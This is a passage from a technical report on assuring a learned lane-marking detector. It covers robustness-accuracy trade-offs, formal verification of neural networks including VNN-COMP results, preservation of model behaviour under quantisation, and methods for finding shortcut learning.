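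The proof was correct, but the guarantee covered images that had changed into other digits. In terms of the three premises, the model was stable in regions where the intended label changed. A smaller radius doesn't fully solve the problem, because the right radius differs from image to image. A better measure of distance would always place images with the same meaning closer together than images with different meanings. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the original task perfectly, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

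Their experiment used 100 digits for each kind of attack, and MNIST is far simpler than a road scene. They chose it because it was the only vision task on which networks were robust to sizeable changes. The size of the effect may therefore differ in lane detection, but the line that disappears within 8 brightness levels shows that the same mechanism also occurs there.

A lane-marking team can test for excessive invariance with pairs of images that differ in one relevant detail. A pair might show a continuous line and the same line with a three-metre gap, or a stretch of road before and after a crew removes old paint. The detector passes only if its output changes in the right way. The pairs should include faint lines, because small pixel changes matter most there. Without such pairs, a detector that misses relevant changes can still score well on robustness.

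### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Robust training usually searches for harmful changes to the inputs during training and applies them to the examples. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that this improves accuracy on ordinary images when data are scarce but reduces it when data are plentiful. They also constructed a case in which the loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

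In their example, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also *d* weak features, each normally distributed with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1. With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

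The general result is that if a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under attack is at most:

δ × p / (1 − p)

Here *p* is the reliability of the strong feature. For *p* = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is at most 19% accurate under attack. More data would not help, because the conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from the task itself.

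Yang and colleagues reply that the two classes overlap in the constructed example, but the classes in the four real image datasets they measured are separated. They prove that for any r-separated data there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust up to distance r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Changing the image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

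Defining this classifier requires knowing every possible member of every class, which is what training is supposed to establish. The proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. Yang and colleagues attribute the observed loss of accuracy to current training methods, which generalise poorly. They reduced the problem on two datasets with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

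For lane markings, both sides are probably right, but about different images. Fresh paint on dark asphalt is well separated from bare road, so a loss of accuracy on those images would point to the training method. Worn paint fades gradually into bare road, so the two classes meet and some conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. Labelling borderline stretches "cannot tell" creates a gap between the remaining classes, but the car will still drive over those stretches.

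A team that uses robust training should therefore report recall and precision on ordinary images before and after that training, with separate figures for worn lines. A loss of one percentage point in precision could make the detector fail the York requirement of 0.995.

### Robustness as a separate requirement

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe. AMLAS requires at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness, described as performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but are similar to it. The example is again a stop-sign detector that needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90. To be robust, it must also reach this figure across a table of conditions, including four levels of rain,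 four of fog and three degrees of damage to the sign.

Shahbeigi and colleagues, also from York, say that they depart from AMLAS. They define robustness as safe behaviour across the variations in the ODD, and attach the performance requirements to partial domains that together cover the whole ODD. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the AMLAS example also repeats its performance requirement under other conditions. Their version has the advantage of tying each number to a stated domain. The AMLAS wording leaves unclear whether the detector must reach 0.90 for each of the 21 values in the table, for each of their 1,728 combinations, or only on average.

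Neither version requires local robustness. A detector could reach its target in every partial domain and still miss a line when a few pixels change, because the target is an average over images. It therefore makes sense to write two separately named requirements, one for performance in each part of the ODD and one for how far the output may move under a stated small change. The small changes should not alter the correct output.

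Even a detector that meets both can be wrong everywhere. Suppose the detector learned to follow the white lines at roadworks because the annotators had marked those instead of the yellow ones. It passes every test against those labels, and its output stays the same in noise, fog and darkness. The three-premise argument fails at the equality f(x_i) = g(x_i), which came from the labels, not from a robustness test. Robustness is needed to extend an answer from an example to the region around it, but it extends wrong answers too, so making this detector more robust would only make it follow the white lines more reliably.

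## Proving properties of the model and of its deployed version

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a region, rather than searching for harmful input changes.

A verifier takes a network, usually in the ONNX file format, an input region and a condition on the output. *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (ISO/IEC, 2023), the second part of the ISO/IEC standard on neural-network robustness (ISO/IEC 24029-2), gives three possible results: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. Most tools look for an input in the region that violates the condition. Showing that none exists proves the property. If a tool finds one, anybody can check it by running the network on it. An inconclusive answer usually means that the tool ran out of time or that its estimates were too rough, and an assessor has to treat the property as unproved even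 if it is true.

For the lane-marking detector, a useful property is that the reported line moves by at most 0.20 metres when the image changes by less than a stated amount. This local robustness is needed to extend a test result to nearby images.

### Interval bounds on a network with two neurons

The simplest method of proof works on this small network:

y = 0.5 + relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

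Here relu(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. At the point (0.6, 0.2), y is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0 = 0.9. Suppose each input can vary by *e* in either direction, and we want to prove that y stays above 0. The verifier calculates the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities it depends on.

| Quantity | Range for e = 0.1 | Range for e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
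| x₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| relu(x₁ − x₂) | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 1.2 |
| relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 0 to 0.6 |
| y | 0.7 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 1.7 |

At e = 0.1, y lies between 0.7 and 1.1, which proves the property. At e = 0.4, the lower bound is −0.1, so the verifier can neither prove nor disprove the property, although the true minimum is 0.3. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest value of the first relu with the highest value of the second, and no input produces both. The second relu reaches its highest value, 0.6, only at (1.0, 0.6), where the first is 0.4.

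Branching fixes this by dividing the region and bounding each part separately. If the verifier cuts the region at x₁ = 0.8, the lower bound is 0.1 in both parts, which completes the proof. If it instead halves the range of x₁, one half is still undecided and has to be halved again, so the proof needs two cuts. The choice of cuts therefore affects how much computation the proof takes, and tools choose cuts differently.

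A verifier can also branch on the neurons, treating each relu as either on or off. Once both are fixed, y is linear and its minimum is easy to find. This gives the exact answer of 0.3. But *n* undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification is feasible only because many neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small region, and because better bounds eliminate many cases early. The best tools track how each neuron depends on the inputs, which avoids much of the looseness of plain intervals, and branch where that isn't enough.

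### Collision avoidance: properties in physical units

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed large lookup tables that score each possible piece of advice in each encounter, and researchers later trained 45 small networks to approximate the tables. The intended function is therefore written down, which is rare for a learned component. Each network takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

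Engineers can write properties for such a network without mentioning neurons or training data. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, quote the first of ten standard properties, which in words is:

distance ≥ 55,947.691 ft, own speed ≥ 1,145 ft/s and intruder's speed ≤ 60 ft/s ⇒ score for "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500

The property concerns a slow aircraft about 17 kilometres away. It sets an upper limit on the score for "clear of conflict", where lower scores are better, but doesn't guarantee that the network gives this advice, because another score could be lower.

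Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that verification originally took from seconds to days, and that some tasks never finished. In 2026, three tools each decided all 186 tasks with a time limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. A counterexample alone doesn't show whether the property, the lookup table or the network is at fault. Engineers can narrow this down by looking up the same encounter in the table. If the table also violates the property, the property was too strict or the table is wrong. Otherwise, the network has approximated the table badly.

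Even when a property is written in physical units, the verifier can prove the wrong statement. The networks operate on rescaled numbers, and the rescaling code is outside the network file. For this property, the physical score is the network's output multiplied by 373.95, plus 7.52, so to prove that the score is at most 1,500, the verifier has to check that the output is at most 3.991. If an engineer forgot the conversion and entered 1,500, the verifier would be checking a physical limit of about 561,000, and a successful proof would provide almost no evidence of safety. Alberti and colleagues call this mismatch between the written property and the checked one the "embedding gap".

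CAISAR, an open-source platform from the French research institute CEA-List, adds the conversion to the network as extra operations, so engineers can state the property in physical units. The extra operations make the proofs harder. PyRAT, one of the verifiers CAISAR can call, decided six of the ten properties in their rescaled form but only two in physical units, and ran out of time on the rest. Another verifier, maraboupy, reported counterexamples to three true properties. Alberti and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between double- and single-precision arithmetic caused a similar error on a fourth property. A team should therefore run every reported counterexample through the original network before acting on it.

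### Camera images: no formula for a lane marking

According to ISO/IEC, engineers can state global properties, which hold for all valid inputs, when each input has its own meaning, as in collision avoidance. This is harder when individual inputs have no such meaning. A single pixel has none, for example, and no formula over pixels defines "contains a lane marking". Verification of neural networks that process camera images therefore deals mostly with local robustness around labelled images, and a proof for one image doesn't extend to other images.

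The proved regions can also be very small. The MetaRoom competition tasks concern indoor object recognition under small camera movements, such as a shift of 10 micrometres or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 tasks. But with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a turn of 0.00025 degrees moves the image by less than a hundredth of a pixel, and a camera behind a windscreen vibrates far more than that.

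Properties can again be stated in physical terms if a second network generates the images. Another set of tasks, LinearizeNN, uses a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A generator network produces the camera view from the aircraft's distance to the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with these four inputs, so a property can relate the steering command to the aircraft's position. Several tools decided all 60 tasks.

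A lane-marking team could do the same and require the reported line to be within 0.66 metres of the position given to the generator. The proof would cover only images that the generator can produce. If the generator uses only two numbers to represent all variation in the scene, it is unlikely to cover spray, worn paint and old lines showing through new asphalt. The generator becomes part of the specification, so the team has to show that the generated images match real ones, which is also the difficulty with a simulator.

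### What property languages can express

Most verifiers read properties written in the VNN-LIB language. Its first version allowed only linear constraints on the inputs and outputs of one network, which can express local robustness but not a comparison between two runs. The mirror rule for the lane-marking detector needs such a comparison because it relates the output for an image to the output for its mirror image.

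CAISAR has a richer language in which engineers can name several networks, feed the output of one into another, and do arithmetic on the results. It translates such a property into one large network that existing verifiers accept. Alberti and colleagues tried two examples, but the verifiers proved neither property. In the first, one network's output became the input of a second, whose answer had to stay the same under small changes. Two verifiers timed out after an hour, and a third failed to prove the property, probably because it found a counterexample. In the second, two networks with five inputs had to agree to within 0.125 everywhere, and every verifier timed out.

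*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a second version of the language that removes some of these restrictions. It allows several networks, several inputs and outputs, and constraints on values inside a network. A property can declare that two networks are identical, which the mirror rule needs, or that they share a structure but have different weights. A verifier can then reuse results from one network when checking the other. Roy, Antony and colleagues also checked the language's definition in Agda, a program for verifying mathematical proofs.

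Tools have also become better at proving properties. The 2026 competition included 50 tasks on pairs of collision-avoidance networks that apparently share a structure. The winning tool proved the property in 46 tasks and refuted it in the other four. These tasks may be easier than the comparison in the CAISAR paper, so the result doesn't show that a current tool would solve that comparison.

No version of VNN-LIB provides the missing definition of a lane marking. The mirror rule is easy to state in VNN-LIB 2.0, but a detector that ignores the camera image can still satisfy it.

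### What the verifiers solved in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 main sets of tasks. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 main sets with 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them (94%). It proved 1,982 properties (59% of all tasks) and found counterexamples to 1,182 (35%), so the 94% measures how often the tool reached an answer, not how safe the networks are.

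| Set of tasks | Parameters in the network | Tasks | Proved by the winner | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Camera movement (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
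| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Robustly trained classifiers, chosen as hard | Not stated | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every task for the largest network but left more than a third undecided for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller but use operations that are harder to bound. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues wrote that verification tools were limited either by the number of neurons or by the number of inputs that could change. The VGG16 tasks, which range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values, show that both limits have risen.

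The tasks closest to road perception gave mixed results. For a simplified object detector that takes 52 × 52 pixel images, the winner proved 66 of 72 properties. Each property required at least one predicted box to keep finding the same object under small changes. For the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1 in most layers, no tool proved any property.

A team can't use these shares to estimate its own chances of success, because the competition's contributors chose the tasks. A third of the tasks come from the sentence classifier, and without them the winner's share falls to 91%. For several image sets, the contributors removed images that a basic method could already verify. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that tries an attack and then a single round of bounds, decided 46% of all tasks. A team could start with a similar tool and use those that need more computation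 only on the tasks left undecided.

Networks trained to be easy to verify still lose a lot of accuracy. One classifier of small photographs in the hard set classifies 57% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove it correct throughout a radius of 8 brightness levels for only 35%. The photographs are general ones in ten categories, so the figures don't transfer to lane markings, but a detector that has to find 91% of lines would miss that requirement with losses of this size.

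### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program and can contain errors. Counterexamples are easy to check, but a false proof may go unnoticed, since the competition penalises a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. It came tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers on other sets. The contributors of the transformer set had already removed images with easily found counterexamples, and warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools. ACT may use a better method for transformers, but an assessor shouldn't accept those 200 proofs without confirmation.

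Some tools also report that a property holds without having proved it. SobolBox samples the network and searches near the extreme outputs, and its developers call its verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". Verifiers can also now be built quickly. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and it decided 3,108 tasks without a recorded error. A proof that a separate, simpler program can check is better evidence than a tool's verdict, whoever wrote the tool. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

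Rounding is a further difficulty, because many verifiers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while a computer rounds after nearly every operation. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output misses its limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. In VNN-LIB 2.0, whoever writes a property can use the number type "real" to explicitly permit reasoning with exact numbers, accepting that the result may not hold for the running network.

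### From the trained network to the one in the vehicle

Engineers usually train the network on large computers with 32-bit numbers, but the vehicle has a smaller processor, so they often quantise the network, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. This makes it smaller and faster but changes its outputs. Even with the same number format, the order of operations can change the result. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, because 2049 isn't representable and rounds down, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. A compiler may reorder such sums, or keep some intermediate results at higher precision than others.

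The draft aviation standard ED-324 puts a document between the two versions, the machine learning model description. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, explain that it has to define every operation in the network and how the operations connect, without anything that matters only for training, such as the learning rate. Engineers then implement the description and show that the deployed model preserves its meaning. The authors, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, distinguish four levels of detail:

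- Level 0 gives the mathematical formulas.
- Level 1 adds the number formats and what happens when a result is too large. An 8-bit integer, for example, can't hold 127 + 1.
- Level 2 fixes the order of all elementary operations and the approximations for functions such as the exponential.
- Level 3 assigns operations to the hardware and fixes the rounding, so that the deployed model reproduces the trained one bit for bit.

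ONNX more or less reaches level 0. It does not reach level 1 because it records number formats but does not define what happens when a result exceeds their range. A working group is preparing a stricter profile for safety uses.

Bit-for-bit agreement is expensive, so Valot and colleagues require only that the deployed model still meet every limit that the trained model met. Let f be the true answer, f₁ the trained model, f₂ the deployed model, M an error measure and R its limit. Engineers look for a budget g and a margin ε such that:

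if M(f, f₁) ≤ R − g, and f₁ and f₂ differ by at most ε on every test input, then M(f, f₂) ≤ R

For the average absolute error, g is ε. If the lane-marking detector is allowed an average error of 0.10 metres and the trained model's average error is 0.08 metres, the deployed model's outputs can differ from the trained model's by up to 0.02 metres. The people who implement the model then only need to compare the two sets of outputs, without the labels or the error measures.

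The authors tested the method on two helicopter functions, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and one that estimates loads.

| Number format | Largest difference, weight (margin 0.008) | Largest difference, loads (margin 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on the embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit floating point with fewer precision bits (BF16) | 0.02, fails | 0.01, fails |
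| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | 0.01, fails |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02, fails | 0.03, fails |

The margins appear to be too generous. The paper derives them from an error measure based on squared errors, setting the budget from ε² + 2ε × |average signed error|. Positive and negative errors cancel in that average, so the formula can underestimate the increase in squared error. Suppose a model is wrong by +0.1 on one input and −0.1 on another, and deployment makes each error 0.01 larger. The mean squared error rises by 0.0021, while the formula allows for 0.0001. Replacing the average signed error with the average absolute error corrects the formula and reduces both margins to about 0.003. FP16 is then borderline for the weight estimate. The correction would also justify rejecting two formats for the loads, as the paper does even though their differences of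 0.01 are within its stated margin of 0.015. The 32-bit versions pass easily with either formula.

The experiment also left out some of the risks the authors describe. They switched off compiler optimisation, so the results don't show how much an optimising compiler would change. No available code generator supported the weight estimator's recurrent layers, so the authors rebuilt that model by hand from its description, which can introduce errors.

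A tiny numerical difference can change a detector's yes-or-no decision. If the detector reports a line when its confidence exceeds 0.5, a drop from 0.5001 to 0.4999 makes it miss the line. The team can count the test cases whose confidence lies within ε of the threshold. If these include 40 of 10,000 real lines, deployment can lower recall by at most 0.4 percentage points on that test set.

A proof about the trained model covers a whole region of inputs, so agreement between the trained and deployed models on test inputs isn't enough to extend it to the deployed model. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may be insufficient for this step and leave a sound bound on ε to later work. In the earlier calculation, the lane-marking detector's error was at most 0.55 metres in the region around a tested image, 0.11 metres below the York limit. The result holds for the deployed detector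 only if its output differs from the trained one's by no more than 0.11 metres at every point in that region.

A verifier could try to prove this directly, since VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a property to compare a network with its quantised version, but it doesn't allow comparisons between different number types. If the deployed network returns 16-bit numbers and the trained one returns 32-bit numbers, the engineers have to declare both as real, which may hide some of the rounding they wanted to check. They could instead verify the deployed network in its own arithmetic and repeat the proof whenever the number format, compiler or processor changes.

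## Finding learned behaviour that no requirement asked for

A lane-marking detector can meet its accuracy requirements, stay stable under noise and satisfy every property engineers have proved, and still find the lines in a way nobody intended. Aviation's innocuity property covers such behaviour, but nobody can judge whether the behaviour is harmless until it has been found.

### A detector that uses the road edge

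On US highways, the shoulder is the strip between the outermost solid lane marking and the physical border of the road, as *Structured Hough Voting for Vision-based Highway Border Detection* (2014) defines it. Suppose nearly every training image shows a shoulder about 3 metres wide. A network could then locate the right-hand line partly from the paint and partly from the road edge:

reported line = 0.6 × paint + 0.4 × (road edge − 3.0 m)

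Positions are measured to the right of the car. If the shoulder is *s* metres wide, the error is 0.4 × (s − 3.0) metres, which is at most 0.2 metres for shoulders between 2.5 and 3.5 metres wide. On a bridge where the road ends 0.3 metres beyond the line, the detector reports the line 1.08 metres too far to the left. On any bridge longer than 44 metres, the error stays above the York limit of 0.66 metres for too long. The two reported lines are still 2.62 metres apart, so the rule that they must be 2.5 to 4.5 metres apart doesn't catch the error.

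Suppose the test set has 10,000 images, 100 of which show roads without a shoulder. The detector fails on all 100 and on 50 of the others, so it is right on 98.5% of the images. The example ODD has no attribute for shoulder width, so breaking down the results by attribute doesn't separate out those 100 images.

Mohseni and colleagues describe a steering network that learned to respond to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. Such context can help where the lane paint has worn away, because the road edge may then be the best evidence available. The lane detector in *LaneNet* (2018) never mistook a painted arrow for a lane line, which its developers attribute to the large area of the image it takes into account.

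### Why the data leave the choice open

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could separate the two classes: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and location. The network learned location, so it did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Testing on more images with the original layout could not have shown which of the three features it was using.

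Geirhos and colleagues call a rule that passes ordinary tests but fails under other conditions a shortcut. One pneumonia detector had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example from a metal token in the picture. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make predictions that were reasonably good, but not for X-rays from new hospitals.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Those models may behave very differently elsewhere. One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an infectious period of D days. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference.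 The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data, but infections peak at 30% of the population with the first pair and below 5% with the second.

In a structural failure, unlike underspecification, the most accurate model for the training data has to use the unwanted cue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which the network could not always infer from the skin. The road-edge detector has both problems. Where the paint is intact, the paint alone gives the answer, so training on more data could produce a model that ignores the road edge without losing accuracy. But the road edge adds information where the paint is nearly gone, so removing that cue would make the detector less accurate on ordinary roads.

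Larger models still take shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns from real images and found that even the strongest models of the time frequently relied on them.

### Retraining with different seeds

D'Amour and colleagues look for underspecification by comparing models that should be interchangeable:

1. Train several models on the same data with the same settings, and change only the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights.
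2. Confirm that their scores on the ordinary test set are nearly equal.
3. Run them all on stress tests, which examine a particular behaviour. A stress test can compare subgroups, use data from a different source, or alter single images.
4. Check whether the scores spread more than on the ordinary test and more than chance would explain, and whether the ordinary score predicts the stress score.

They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 and 30 of BiT, a larger classifier that starts from a pretrained network. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across copies.

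| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies differed about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and their scores on ordinary images did not predict which copies would do better on pixelated ones. A medical example is more worrying, because a classifier with 20% accuracy is useless regardless of its seed. Ten copies of a network for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from training (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical confidence patterns on the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones on the fifth. A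 lane-marking team that changes its camera supplier could have the same problem.

Small groups produce false alarms because their scores vary by chance. To check for this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled which images belonged to which group and recalculated the spread. They did this for four skin types in a skin-condition classifier. One p-value was 0.03 and the others were 0.29 or above. By chance alone, at least one of four such tests would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. The result is therefore only a reason to look further, and D'Amour and colleagues also treat it that way.

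The comparison can also miss a fault. If every copy uses the road edge to the same extent, they all fail equally on the bridge and their scores show no spread, so the team also has to check how high the scores are. If a fifth of training runs produce a particular fault, there is an 11% chance that none of ten runs will produce it. A wide spread shows that the data and settings don't determine the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the copy in the car is a bad one.

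Seed comparison is also useful without labels. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of the images with unusual settings. A lane-marking team could run ten copies over unlabelled drives and check the places where they disagree most. If the copies rely on the road edge to different degrees, those places will include bridges, even if nobody had thought of shoulders.

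Seeds also affect comparisons between detectors. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model is better than another. A team that retrains its detector and sees a small gain should therefore check whether a new seed alone would have produced it.

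### Changing one factor and holding the rest fixed

Once somebody suspects that the detector relies on the road edge, an experiment can show whether it does. The team takes images with intact paint and uses an image editor to narrow the shoulder by one metre, changing nothing else, so the correct line position stays the same. If the reported line moves 0.4 metres on average, the detector relies on the road edge with the weight in the formula.

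The editing is the main source of false alarms, because a network may react to a blurred seam or an unnatural patch of grass instead of the narrower shoulder. As a control, the team edits the same area in the same way but puts the road edge back where it was. The line should not move. Pairs of real roads avoid the seams but differ in more than shoulder width.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use a test of this kind as ground truth. They add a suspected cue to images that lack it and measure how often the network switches to the class associated with the cue. They treat the network as reliant on the cue if it switches more than 85% of the time, and as free of it if it switches less than 10% of the time. This test gives the most direct evidence of any method discussed here, but it can only detect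 reliance on a cue that somebody already suspects.

### Searching for groups of failures

The simplest method is to look through the failures. Two thirds of the road-edge detector's 150 failures are on roads without a shoulder, and a person reviewing them would probably notice the pattern. Software becomes useful when there are thousands of failures or the pattern is less obvious.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group of inputs whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen amount. The group must also be as coherent as possible, so that people can interpret it. The search needs labelled images from outside the training set, because networks fit their training images almost perfectly. A program represents each image with an embedding or a set of tags, groups similar images, and ranks the groups by error. People then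 look at the worst groups and name what the images in each have in common.

Chance produces many apparent slices. Suppose a program examines 1,000 groups of 50 images, and the detector's true failure rate is 1.5% in every group. About seven groups will still contain four or more failures, an apparent rate of at least 8%. The team therefore has to collect new images with the suspected trait and test the detector on them before accepting that a slice is real.

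Researchers measure the reliability of these methods on datasets where they know the true slices. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a common score, Precision@10. For each true slice, this is the share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching discovered slice that belong to the true slice. The score is generous. If a tenth of all images belong to the true slice, a program that returns 20 random groups of ten images has a 77% chance of scoring at least 0.3. The score also ignores discovered slices that match nothing, so it doesn't measure false alarms. *CB-SLICE* adds a second measure, the share of the whole matched slice that belongs to the true slice, but this ignores unmatched slices too.

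Most of this evidence comes from classifying whole images. *VISLIX* (2025) points out that methods for classifiers are poorly suited to object detection, where an object's immediate surroundings matter. *GH-ESD* (2025) reports that the usual benchmarks also leave out failures that depend on spatial arrangement, and introduces a benchmark for them. A line too close to the road edge is a failure of this kind, so a high score on the older benchmarks is weak evidence that a method would find the bridge. A method of this type can find it only if the labelled images include a road without a shoulder.

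### Attribution maps and concepts

An attribution map marks the pixels that most influenced an output. Engineers might hope that such a map would reveal a shortcut they had not suspected, for example by highlighting the road edge.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether methods such as attribution maps can reveal that a network relies on an unintended cue. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. When the researchers knew the cue and it was visible, attribution maps could confirm that a network relied on it, though they were less effective for the blur. The maps could also highlight a cue in networks that did not use it. When the researchers didn't know the cue and had only images without it, they could not use any of the methods to reliably tell a network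 that relied on the cue from one that did not.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped people who had not heard about the possible cues. Only one method helped those who had, and only for visible cues. It measures how much an output depends on a concept, such as "stripes", that the user has to define first.

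*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly disagrees. It compares types of explanation on a common scale and concludes that some may be effective for unknown cues. Both papers study classification, so neither shows how well maps work for a detector that returns positions.

A map of the bridge cannot mark a missing shoulder, because it can only mark what is in the image. The same problem arises in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which trained a network to tell sheep from cows, with an artificial patch as a cue for sheep. The network often took sheep without the patch for cows, and a map of such a test image could not show the absent patch. The paper instead traces a prediction back to regions of the training images that influenced it.

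Other recent methods look for suspicious cues without a list of them. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) does not validate its scores against known shortcuts, and leaves detection and segmentation to later work. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) finds candidate concepts inside a trained network and suppresses them, which substantially improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on two of its three benchmarks. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses maps to choose regions of an image or of the network's internal features, alters those regions, and measures whether performance changes.

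Altering something and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence than a map alone. Mohseni and colleagues report that designers mostly use interpretability to improve networks, not to support safety assessments. That seems to be the right use for now. An assessor can accept a map as a reason to run the shoulder experiment, but a map that shows nothing suspicious is almost no evidence that the detector is free of shortcuts.

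### Why code coverage has no direct equivalent

Engineers can systematically find unrequested behaviour in conventional software by writing tests from the requirements, running them, and recording which parts of the code execute. Depending on how critical the software is, standards require the tests to cover every statement, every branch, or every condition that can independently change a decision. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) explains that aviation also requires tracing from requirements to code and back, so that a requirement justifies each line of code.

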